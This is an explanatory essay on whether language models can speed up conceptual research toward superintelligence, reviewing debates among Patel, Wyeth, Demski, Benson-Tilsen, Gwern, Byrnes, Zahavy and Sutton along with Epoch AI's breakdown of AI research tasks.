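# Can language models speed up conceptual research toward superintelligence, or do new ideas remain the bottleneck?

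## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In 2026 language models write much of the code in AI research and run many of its experiments. Forecasters disagree about whether the models can also supply new ideas, and about how much that matters for reaching superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. Forecasters who expect models to produce ideas as readily as code will predict much faster progress than those who expect ideas to keep coming from people at the old rate.

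### The challenge of 2025

The best-known version of this dispute dates from August 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why systems that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel reasoned that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a cure in it. Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and said he had no real answer. He guessed that the models already knew enough, particularly in biology, but were not yet quite skilled enough at putting facts together.

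The question became famous when it resurfaced in early 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok reprinted it in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* and reported that Patel had received no good answers. In 2023 Tabarrok had quipped that the models had made such connections but nobody had asked for them; he now found that less clear. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern called it a genuine puzzle, given that tens of millions of people had by then made serious use of chatbots.

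Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, went further, writing on the forum LessWrong that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, replied with a rumour about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis and asked a language model for help. The model proposed a cause for the problem and a modified setup, which worked. The chemist assumed that the idea must be somewhere on the internet, but searched for it using the details and found nothing. Demski asked whether anyone could confirm this story or name another insight from a language model that had helped a scientific or mathematical project and was not available anywhere else.

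Demski thought the answer could plausibly be yes, because predicting text well may require piecing together scattered information into a model of the world that contains things no document states. Demski cited an experiment in which researchers further trained a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris. Demski conceded that the setup was artificial, since people already knew the answer.

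Most of the candidates readers offered were weak. One was an idea for cancer immunotherapy that had impressed an immunologist but nobody had shown to work. Another was a set of five hypotheses from an AI "co-scientist". One of the five matched a laboratory's unpublished finding, but a reader then found that the laboratory had published a related result and given it to the system. A better case was FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, in which a language model wrote millions of short programs inside an evolutionary search. A few of the programs built a record-size "cap set", a collection of grid points in eight dimensions with no three on a line. The objection to this case was that the language model was one component of a larger search system.

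When a reader asked what would count, Wyeth replied that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose, and that the general standard was "conceptual knowledge production". These views date from 2025. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, and METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts three from famous lists. These results meet Wyeth's test for conjectures, so "precisely zero" no longer holds. It is less clear that they meet the general standard, because people came up with the conjectures on those lists. Patel's question has also changed. The opening chapter of one of Patel's 2026 interviews is titled "AI is discovering new proofs. Is that AGI?", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.

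### Two claims that people run together

Conceptual research produces new concepts, framings, questions or methods, rather than carrying out a plan that someone has already specified. The sceptical position is that language models do not speed up conceptual research much (the no-speed-up claim) and that conceptual research is what limits progress toward superintelligence (the bottleneck claim). Either claim could be true without the other.

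Patel and Wyeth asked whether a model had ever had an insight. The no-speed-up claim is closely related, but it is about how fast research moves. A model that never had an original thought could still double a good theorist's output by finding the right old paper or testing a half-formed idea in an afternoon. A model could also produce one brilliant idea a year without speeding up its field. It also matters whether an insight is counterfactual, meaning that it would have come much later, or not at all, without the person or system that had it.

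### How developers train a language model

The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers feed it text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, the quantity to minimise is

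$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

This number, the loss, measures how improbable the text's words were, on average, under the network's predictions. Learning grammar, facts, and any regularity behind the facts that helps predict the next word lowers the loss, which is why Demski expected a world-model to form.

After this stage, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations and on human ratings of its answers. They then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked quickly and automatically, for example with a test suite for code or a known solution to a mathematics problem. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the sequences of steps that led to a right answer more probable. According to an account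 on Simon Willison's weblog, models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and try another approach, although nobody programmed those strategies. The same account attributes most of the capability progress of 2025 to reinforcement learning. It reports that this stage added so much capability per dollar that laboratories gave it computing power they had meant for text prediction, and that models stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs got much longer.

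Much work in mathematics and programming is easy to check. No program can tell whether a proposed concept is worth having, and researchers in a field may take years to decide. Much of the argument over the claim that language models won't speed up conceptual research is about whether the skills they learn on checkable tasks carry over to conceptual work.

### What AI research consists of

A typical piece of AI research starts with an idea, such as a different way of passing information between the layers of a network. Researchers write the code for it, train two small models on a computing cluster, one with the change and one without, and compare the losses. If the change helps, they repeat the experiment at a larger size, where many promising changes stop helping. The inputs to this research are ideas, code, experiments and the computing power, or compute, that the experiments use. The final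 product uses far more compute than the experiments do.

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei named money as the largest source of acceleration. He expected spending on the biggest models to rise about a hundredfold, with faster chips and better algorithms adding to the effect. He also explained that Anthropic calls an architectural innovation that makes training more efficient a "compute multiplier", because it is equivalent to having more compute. An idea with a multiplier of two lets a company train a given model with half the computation. Measuring ideas and hardware in the same unit makes it possible to at least ask how much of past progress came from each. Progress from better methods, rather than more computing power, is called algorithmic progress.

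Only some algorithmic progress is conceptual. The clearest example is the invention of a new architecture, the basic plan of a network. Before 2017, the usual network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, dropped the running summary and let each position draw directly on the other tokens in the passage. This allowed chips to process a whole passage at once during training. No adjustment to an LSTM's settings could have produced a transformer.

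Tuning a transformer is routine research because the options are known before the work starts, which was not true when the transformer was invented. The options might be values for the number of layers, the size of each update to the parameters, or the proportion of code to prose in the training text. A person or an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor) trains a small model for each option and keeps the option whose model has the lowest loss.

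The check is the same in both cases. Even a strange new architecture can be tested by measuring whether it lowers the loss for a given amount of compute. So conceptual research on AI need not be hard to verify in the way philosophy is, although a convincing test at full size can be very expensive.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) draws a similar line for science in general, between AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and August Kekulé's realisation that the benzene molecule is a ring. AlphaFold made enormous progress on a computational problem that scientists already understood. The commentary's test is whether explaining the idea in words makes a person say "I get it now" and lets them build on it. The commentary also warns that "novel" and "useful" are fuzzy terms, because what a field finds interesting depends partly on taste and fashion.

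Some advances in AI are also hard to classify as conceptual or engineering work. Scott Alexander's list of landmark discoveries in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) includes neural networks, deep learning, the transformer and, for 2024, chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Chain of thought required no new architecture, and it is debatable whether it was a concept or very good engineering. A forecaster who counts it as engineering will think conceptual research matters less.

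### Faster tasks and faster fields

A task speed-up is how many times faster a research task goes with AI than without it. Overall acceleration is how many times faster the whole field advances, and it can be far smaller. For example, suppose a project takes four weeks of coding, three weeks of waiting for training runs, and three weeks of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. An agent that codes ten times faster cuts the coding to 0.4 weeks and the whole project from ten weeks to 6.4, so a tenfold task speed-up gives an acceleration of about 1.6. If coding took no time at all, the acceleration would still be only about 1.7.

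The bottleneck also moves in this example. Coding was the largest part of the project at the start, but afterwards thinking takes up nearly half of it. The claim that new ideas are the bottleneck could therefore have been false a few years ago and become true because agents got good at everything else. The arithmetic doesn't account for the different projects that real researchers would run if coding took less time.

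Task speed-ups are currently very uneven. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 Redwood Research post on software engineering, forecast that by the end of that year AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person years or even decades. The forecast covered only tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the expected task length was something like hours or days.

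A larger volume of output also does not show that research has accelerated. METR, which evaluates AI systems, notes that submissions to the preprint server arXiv have doubled in some areas in under twelve months, but that the value of the additional work is hard to measure. In computer security, databases of known software flaws have been growing considerably faster than databases of flaws that attackers exploit.

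### What the four combinations imply

| | Conceptual research limits progress | Something else limits progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Models speed it up little** | AI advances at about the rate at which people have ideas, however cheap code becomes | AI advances with computing power and engineering, and models speed up the engineering |
| **Models speed it up a lot** | The scarce input becomes plentiful and progress accelerates sharply | Ideas are abundant but wait for experiments and chips |

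People who hold both sceptical claims often conclude that superintelligence is far off. Alexander disputes that inference, while granting for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is necessary. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted $a$ years will last about $a$ more. In the usual version, the chance of still waiting after a further $t$ years is $a/(a+t)$. The transformer is nine years old, which gives even odds of an equally large discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a discovery as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the odds are even within sixteen years and 25% within about five. This prior is crude and depends heavily on which discovery one counts from, but it seems enough to show that superintelligence could require a new idea without being decades away.

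Cheap computing also helps human researchers look for a new paradigm, even if AI contributes no ideas. A commenter on the essay *foom and doom 1* puts the price of $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, perhaps roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, at $200,000, and expects it to fall to about $30,000 in five years. At those prices, many more people can afford to test an unusual architecture at a large scale.

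The most dramatic forecasts come from people who accept the bottleneck claim but reject the no-speed-up claim. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a personal forecast, predicts that transformers will not themselves become transformative AI but will speed up the search for whatever does. For that reason, it leans toward the short end of its range of two to ten years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said something similar. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, quotes him as betting on another architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs", which people should look for with AI's help. Marcus takes this as a concession that scaling will not suffice. The quoted words don't go that far, since someone can expect a better architecture without thinking that progress will stall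 without it. If models did find such architectures, each generation could help design a better successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Others reject the claim that new ideas are the bottleneck. On the scaling view, which Gwern set out in an interview with Patel, deep learning advances through compute, data and trial and error. Astral Codex Ten adds that new paradigms have historically mattered when scaling an old one stopped improving results. It argues that language models still improve with scale, and that the laboratories already have proposals to try when they stop. If this is right, the models' lack of originality would hardly slow AI progress, since they already help with the engineering. A model with ten times as many good ideas as its developers would not speed up progress much either, because it would mostly add to the experiments already waiting for chips.

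## The arguments that language models cannot supply new ideas, and what each predicts

The arguments that language models won't speed up conceptual research differ in how much they would prove. Some, if sound, would show that a language model cannot have a new idea at all. Others would show only that a model has new ideas rarely, or at a cost few people would pay. A single confirmed new idea from a model would refute the first conclusion but would be only weak evidence against the second.

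### Incapacity and low rate

Suppose a model that receives a request for a research idea returns a good and original one with probability $p$. After $N$ independent requests, the chance that at least one such idea exists is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and ten million people ask once each, the models will produce about ten good ideas, and almost no user will have seen one. People would then see roughly what Demski's readers saw in 2025, a few stories that nobody could quite confirm and no visible change in how scientists work. Wyeth made a similar point about the stuck chemist, that models may suggest many ideas and people pass on only the stories in which the idea worked.

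Incapacity means that $p$ is zero, so asking again never helps. If $p$ is low, asking again helps, but each good idea costs $c/p$, where $c$ is the cost of producing and judging one candidate. Computing gets cheaper every year, but an expert's reading time does not. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge a candidate and one in a thousand is good, each good idea takes about 167 hours of reading, roughly a month of work. The expert might well have had a better idea in that time. A low $p$ can therefore prevent a speed-up just as effectively as incapacity does, until somebody raises $p$ or automates the judging.

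One reader of Demski's question proposed testing whether a model, working alone, can generate and recognise genuine scientific insights at least as often as human scientists do. That test fits better here than asking whether a model has ever produced such an insight. Another commenter thought arguing about fundamental incapacity was rarely productive, since a machine with unlimited resources could solve almost anything, and that the real dispute is about what models can do with limited resources. Wyeth, however, holds the stronger view that language models seem literally incapable of a specific type of thinking.

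### Working within concepts and making new ones

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave one of the fullest statements of the sceptical case in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Demski. Much of it builds on Benson-Tilsen's earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), and the discussion beneath that post.

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes "algebraic" work, which manipulates concepts a field already has, from the work of inventing new ones. Inventors of concepts make sense of the existing material, then treat their concepts as new material to make sense of, and so on. Human mathematics mixes the two kinds of work, and it is hard to say in advance how much of a problem's difficulty is algebraic. On this view, models will make gains wherever people have opened up a domain and left algebraic work to do. When a reader brought up AlphaEvolve,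 a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic score selects among them, Benson-Tilsen replied that such gains were to be expected and indicated little.

Benson-Tilsen then warns against reasoning from broad categories. Adjusting a web page and devising a new algorithm are both "programming", but success at the first is weak evidence about the second. Benson-Tilsen's own example is self-play, in which a system learns by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. Evolution and children also use something one could call self-play, but a much richer kind, so AlphaZero does not show that the full power of self-play is close. "Research" is a similarly broad category. It includes both proving an unproved statement and thinking of a concept that mathematicians then want to use, and the second is considerably rarer.

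A person who talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, can usually also recognise the same structure in an unfamiliar setting, or work out what changes when one property is removed. Benson-Tilsen thinks we can't infer this ability from a model's fluency, because developers optimise models for tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data. In Benson-Tilsen's view, a model can combine its concepts in new ways, but the concepts do not develop or adapt to fit a new context. Demski had noticed a similar problem. Models explained textbook category theory flawlessly but made basic mistakes once a question departed from the textbook, though Demski had not yet tried the newer reasoning models on it.

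Benson-Tilsen agrees that automating the laborious parts of research would bring general intelligence somewhat sooner, but thinks it unlikely to speed up the relevant research by much more than a factor of two. He argues that someone with ten times as much spare time does not have ten times as many fundamental ideas. In his view, such ideas take deep context and long struggle, and most researchers never have one, while a lucky researcher has one.

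Demski disputed both the boundary and the estimate. He argued that a model training on harder and harder theorems will eventually have to invent abstractions in its chain of thought to improve, so algebraic skill, pushed far enough, would turn into conceptual skill. On the estimate, he argued that fields differ in how large their useful ideas are. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by finding several modest improvements, and an engineer might improve rocket engines a few times in a career without being a genius. Demski thinks past AI progress looks more like this, and asked why the remaining progress should be entirely different. Benson-Tilsen's answer was essentially a prior: piles of steel do not turn into bridges unless someone has worked out how bridges bear loads. That seems a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't establish how many ideas are missing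 or how large they are.

They also disagreed about what would count as a model's own idea. Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if the thinker arrived at it independently, even if someone else had it first. Children mostly learn what a chair is this way and attach the word afterwards. Demski cited experiments like the one with the unnamed city. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a label to something it already represented. Demski thought this was a god-of-the-gaps argument, in which the sceptic counts only what models have not yet done.

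Benson-Tilsen named results that would be surprising. One is a model that comes up with many mathematical concepts on its own that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as their colleagues' concepts. Another is a model that performs as well as current ones after training on 300 times less data, though Benson-Tilsen later thought the figure should perhaps be 1,000 or 3,000. The first test requires many concepts because a short script could print definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and some would probably be both new and useful. A model would change Benson-Tilsen's mind if it produced concepts comparable in quality to a human scientist's, at a comparable rate, in a field that needs them.

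Benson-Tilsen suggested a cleaner experiment: remove every mention of angular momentum from a model's training text, then check whether the model could pick up the concept from examples. The experiment turned out to be hard to specify. Benson-Tilsen found that physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone explicitly developed the cross product, the operation in its modern definition, so it was unclear which neighbouring concepts the experimenter would also have to delete. Benson-Tilsen concluded that most concepts are big and "smeared out" over intellectual history.

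People who already drew this distinction still draw it after the mathematical results of 2026. In *What Is Creativity?* (2026), Federico Aschieri says that leading models have abundant "analytic" intelligence, which solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, and that they sometimes surpass people at it. For Aschieri, the open question is whether they also have "synthetic" intelligence, which produces new concepts that are general and worth having in their own right.

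### Posing the question

Wyeth first argues that a model may solve a new problem when the user has laid the groundwork and asked the right question, but that asking the right question is the hard part. One researcher on the theory of agents reported that models had produced insights useful for that research, but very rarely and only after the researcher had done 90% of the work of setting up the problem.

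Wyeth argues that conceptual insight does not generally consist of many small steps of the same kind, for much the same reason that no series of adjustments to an LSTM's settings would have produced a transformer. Wyeth therefore rejects the argument, which an optimist might make, that a model advancing by some small amount $\varepsilon$ each time can cover any distance with enough repetitions, since $N$ repetitions advance it by $N\varepsilon$.

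One commenter replied by describing how the missing skill might develop. A model would attempt open mathematical problems, and a proof checker would mark its attempts. The model would fail at most of them until it learned to try simpler cases and related problems first, as human mathematicians often do. Training would then reward it for choosing good sub-questions, because those lead to solutions. Some of the answers to these sub-questions would be new results, and a model that had learned to find them would have learned to pose novel problems without being asked.

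Another participant pointed out that an ability does not arise just because it would be useful. Telepathy would be useful to animals in social situations, but evolution has not produced it. Training can strengthen a skill only if some setting of the network's parameters implements it and the training procedure can find that setting. This is correct, but telepathy is an extreme comparison, because models can already break problems into parts to some degree. The open question is how far that skill can extend. I expect it to extend furthest where the final goal is fixed, since training then rewards sub-questions that help reach that goal. A question that opens a new field may not help with any existing goal.

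Wyeth's position would be hard to defend if models began to pose questions without groundwork from a user, and specialists then adopted those questions as their own research problems.

### Thinking in the background

Gwern argues that language models lack mechanisms that people use to produce new ideas. A deployed model's parameters are frozen, so it cannot learn from what it has just worked out, and Gwern knows of no one with comparable amnesia who produced major new work. Models also think only when prompted, whereas people go on thinking while they rest and can suddenly have an idea about something they have not considered for years. Gwern connects this with the default mode network, a set of brain regions that becomes active when a person is not concentrating on a task.

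Gwern's guess is that the brain constantly pairs stored facts and brings only the interesting results to consciousness. The essay proposes a "day-dreaming loop" that would do the same for language models:

1. A program draws two items at random from a large store of text.
2. A language model looks for a deep and non-obvious connection between them, such as a shared problem, an analogy or a revealing contradiction.
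3. A second model acts as critic and scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best results to the store, where later draws can pair them with other items.

Drawing two items at a time is probably enough, because the program can combine three by pairing a stored combination of two with a third. It would also be hard to run out of pairs. A store of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or about 500 billion for a million items, and every idea the program saves adds another $n$.

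Almost all of those pairs are useless, which makes the loop expensive. Gwern uses the human case to estimate a rough upper bound of 20 to 1 for the ratio of background thinking to ordinary work. Few customers would pay twenty times the price for an occasional insight. Gwern therefore expects developers to run such loops themselves, both to do research and to make training data for cheaper models.

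The critic seems to me a bigger problem than the cost. Suppose one pair in 100,000 yields a valuable idea, and the critic accepts 90% of valuable ideas and only 1% of worthless ones. Even with a critic that good, only about one accepted idea in 1,100 would be valuable, because worthless candidates are so common. The loop saves what the critic accepts, so it would soon be pairing worthless ideas with each other. Gwern raises a version of this problem, calling the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asking whether something more reliable should review ideas before the program saves them. AlphaEvolve avoids the problem because it uses an automatic score in place of a critic.

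If Gwern is right, the obstacles are cost and engineering, since anyone can build the loop. Benson-Tilsen would not expect the loop to be enough, and thinks that even a model trained continually by roughly today's methods would fail to pick up analogies quickly and rework its concepts. The loop might then produce mostly clever combinations of existing concepts.

If frozen models often produced insights without a background process, that would show that the machinery Gwern says they lack is unnecessary. It would also count against Gwern's argument if someone ran the loop at great expense, with a reliable critic, and got only puns and trivia.

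### A different kind of learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain's learning algorithms imply for AI, thinks frozen parameters are a symptom of a deeper problem. He argues in his 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that copying the output of people who are learning gives a model their output but not the process that changed their minds. When a model sees people write X in situation Y during its first stage of training, it becomes more likely to write X in situation Y. A person who hears a colleague say X might instead ask what the colleague means and then work out whether it is true. Byrnes thinks imitation has this limit however much reinforcement learning contributes to current models.

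If so, long conceptual projects should be the hardest to automate. A theorist in the fifth year of a project thinks with concepts that did not exist in the first year, but a model with fixed parameters has to reconstruct such concepts from notes at the start of every session.

A commenter on the post accused Byrnes of putting "somewhat arbitrary constraints" on what counts as continual learning. The commenter argued that a system that filled a database with the practical knowledge of a thousand unwritten textbooks would have learned a great deal, even if its parameters never changed. Others expect that models will soon update their parameters as they learn. One reader pointed to February 2026 work by Sakana AI that turns a document directly into a small update to a model.

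People in the field disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. Sholto Douglas, also of Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

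Astral Codex Ten adds that a new learning algorithm might spread very quickly once someone finds it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but laboratories spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale. They now have enough chips to train a model the size of a human brain with a new algorithm. This reply doesn't dispute Byrnes's diagnosis, only how long a delay it implies.

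Byrnes's claim would look wrong if a language-model agent spent months in an unfamiliar field and, without being retrained, kept improving by using concepts it had formed along the way. If the agent only accumulated notes and got no better at using them, that would support his claim.

### The jump to new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Tom Zahavy (2026) uses the discovery of general relativity to argue that language models cannot supply new ideas. Zahavy adopts the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a known rule to a case to predict the result, induction infers a rule from many cases and their results, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but calls them "structurally incapable"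 of the abductive leap to new axioms.

Induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory left almost nothing unexplained. By the early twentieth century, experiments had shown that gravitational and inertial mass agree to about one part in a billion, which fitted Newton's theory. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would not have developed a new theory of space and time, because the errors in Newton's theory were already close to zero.

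Deduction could have done much of the later work on general relativity. Zahavy thinks a modern model with Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive the theory. It might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 his collaborator Marcel Grossmann found nearly the right mathematical object, but he and Einstein discarded it because they wrongly believed it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. But deduction cannot supply its own premises, and the key premise came from Einstein's thought in 1907 that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He later imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects in the box would appear to fall exactly as they do on Earth, so he concluded that acceleration and gravity were locally the same.

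Zahavy stresses that Einstein reached his idea by imagining a physical experience that he had no words or symbols for. A model that knows physics only through text would lack the material to do the same. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a "world model", a learned simulation in which an AI system can act, for instance by cutting the cable of a simulated lift to see what happens.

The argument about prediction error applies to a program fitted to astronomical measurements, but it is weaker against a language model. A user can ask a language model which facts current theory accepts without explaining. The exact agreement of inertial and gravitational mass is an obvious answer, even though it caused no errors in the predictions of Newton's theory. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations. The paper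 also concedes that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden rule from a few examples, already tests the leap to an explanation, though without the physical imagination. Models have since become good at such puzzles. The paper's remaining claim is that some discoveries need simulated sensation, but a single discovery by an unusually visual thinker can't establish how many do.

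It is also unclear how much this bears on AI research. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences and suggests that something other than physical experience would provide the grounding in mathematics and computer science. General relativity also had to wait years for its decisive observations, whereas a new architecture can be tested without such a wait.

The natural test of Zahavy's claim is to train a model only on text from before 1907. If the model stated the equivalence of gravity and acceleration without hints from someone who knew the answer, Zahavy would be wrong. It would be even stronger evidence against the claim if a text-only model proposed a new physical principle today and experiments confirmed it.

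### Learning from human text alone

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk by Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He argues that generative systems learn from examples and produce output that resembles them. If the output is good, its quality usually comes from the examples. If it goes beyond the examples and is truly novel, the system has no way to evaluate it. For factual questions, people call such output hallucination.

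Benson-Tilsen gives another reason to doubt that models can learn from text how to produce new ideas. Mathematicians publish the cleaned-up result and leave out nearly all the false starts and discarded combinations that led to it. A few, such as Pólya and Hadamard, described their own thinking, but even they could not observe most of it. A model trained on published work therefore learns from the results with little of the process that produced them.

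Demski replies that text limits a model's ability only in the first stage of training. A model that learns by imitation is at best as good as the work people can produce in quantity. Training on human ratings raises the limit to the quality people can recognise, which is higher because judging is easier than producing. Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker raises it to whatever the checker can test, which can be far beyond human ability. The missing process matters less at this stage, because the model generates its own attempts, including false starts, and training reinforces those that lead to results the checker accepts.

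The reply has held up well where checkers exist. Willison noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's models solved ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison added that OpenAI did not say how many attempts had failed. These solutions don't refute Sutton's complaint, which was about systems that cannot evaluate their own results, but they do mean that it applies less and less to the leading models.

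Sutton has another objection, which a checker would not resolve. Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* summarises it as the view that language models cannot learn on the job, so an architecture that can will make them obsolete. This is close to Byrnes's position, and the same evidence would refute both. The narrower argument about text would be refuted if a model trained only on human writing, without a checker or ratings, regularly produced good ideas that were not in its sources. The unnamed-city experiment is a very small instance of this.

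### No cheap check

Much of the disagreement is now about what can be checked automatically. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a computer can verify every step of a model's proof, but it can't determine whether a framework such as category theory or the Bayesian approach to probability was worth inventing. A sceptical reader of Demski's question made this point in 2025 and expected models mainly to shorten the feedback loop on conjectures that mathematicians had already chosen. The same reader was too pessimistic in considering solutions to long-standing problems very speculative, but the point about frameworks doesn't depend on that.

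Benson-Tilsen compares this with evolution. Natural selection acted on whole lives, so it favored a genetic change that improved people's thinking over twenty years as strongly as one that helped within half a second. Developers mostly train on short tasks with clear results, and they choose training methods based on small training runs. The comparison predicts systems with uneven abilities, which make the easy gains very efficiently but make little progress on skills that take years to show their value.

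Developers could work around the missing check in at least two ways. They could train a model on problems that a useful concept makes easier, which can reward the concept indirectly. They might even score a proposed definition by how many later proofs it shortens, though that would miss concepts whose uses nobody has thought of yet. They could also train on human judgement, with the limit that Demski described. People recognise many good ideas that they could not have had themselves, but they also overlook some for decades, and a model trained on their ratings would learn to overlook the same ones.

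The argument is much weaker for AI research, where researchers can test their ideas. Demski contrasts this with AI safety, where even specialists find it hard to evaluate an idea. If the lack of an easy way to check ideas is what holds models back, they should become good at proposing architectures and training methods well before they become good at philosophy or the theory of alignment. That order would be uncomfortable, and it would make the argument a weaker reason to conclude that superintelligence must wait for human ideas.

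If models trained only on checkable tasks improved just as quickly at work with no checkable answer, that would count against the argument that a lack of checkable answers limits their progress. Specialists would have to judge that work without knowing which ideas came from a model.

### Who has changed their mind

In a note that Willison quoted in March 2026, Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days", and credited the model with creative problem solving as well as deduction. The mathematician Daniel Litt has similarly written that he underrated the pace of improvement. Both were responding to solved problems, so their revised views are not much evidence about whether models can supply new concepts.

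*Beliefs and position mid 2026* records a change of view only on whether language models can speed up research. The models of 2026 made its author more confident that transformers will help find their own successor.

Demski had already moved toward shorter forecasts before the debate, because OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was a sign that laboratories could change their methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. Demski acknowledged that the forecast was unstable. The median date for superintelligence tended to be decades away after Demski talked with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after Demski talked with people who expect it soon. Arguments on both sides can evidently move a specialist back and forth, which is a reason to look for observations instead.

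Benson-Tilsen's view has changed only a little. In 2026 a reader asked whether AI solutions to open mathematical problems had made a difference, citing two problems posed by Paul Erdős and an inequality that researchers discovered and proved with AI. Benson-Tilsen answered "Very little / hard to evaluate", not having examined the results in detail, and repeated that proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that mathematicians find interesting. Benson-Tilsen would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians began to take many concepts directly from models' reasoning and build theories on them.

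In another exchange, Benson-Tilsen conceded that some parts of concept formation might be open to faster feedback, so models may soon form new concepts in a partial and impoverished way. Large numbers of concepts as useful as human ones would still be a surprise to Benson-Tilsen. The remaining claim is about rate and quality, which is more plausible than a claim of incapacity but also harder to refute. Benson-Tilsen has already allowed that even "a novel math concept that mathematicians then find interesting" might be a poor category, because it may include easy cases that models can reach without being close to general intelligence.

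## Splitting AI research into tasks and measuring which ones speed up

Benson-Tilsen's remaining claim is about how often models produce good concepts, so a list of solved problems can't settle it. A better test would measure how fast each kind of research goes with and without AI. In 2026, AI companies and outside groups published a lot of data like this. Most of it covers writing code and running experiments, which leave records that a program can count.

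### The six phases of AI research

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposes a list of everything AI researchers do. The list is meant to counter "streetlighting", Epoch AI's term for extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's tasks for computer researchers are too vague to help, since "developing solutions involving software" covers nearly the whole job. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six phases. The last column below, which is not Epoch AI's, shows how much of each phase is conceptual research.

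| Phase | Typical work | Conceptual research in it |
|---|---|---|
| **Decide** | Choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | A lot, when the choice is about which question to ask |
| **Design** | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Most of the ideas, few of the specifications |
| **Build** | Code and datasets | Little |
| **Run** | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Almost none |
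| **Analyse** | Making sense of experiments, models, deployments and outside work | Some, when a result needs a new explanation |
| **Communicate** | Findings, feedback, status reports, decisions | Little |

The decide phase depends heavily on research taste, which is skill at choosing the problems, ideas and experiments worth pursuing. People disagree about how soon AI will acquire taste, so Epoch AI broke down the tasks that require it in more detail than the others. One task that requires taste is deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

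Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person supervises, and at 5 people are hardly involved. Epoch AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. The task list describes research as people do it now, and AI systems might make progress in ways it doesn't include.

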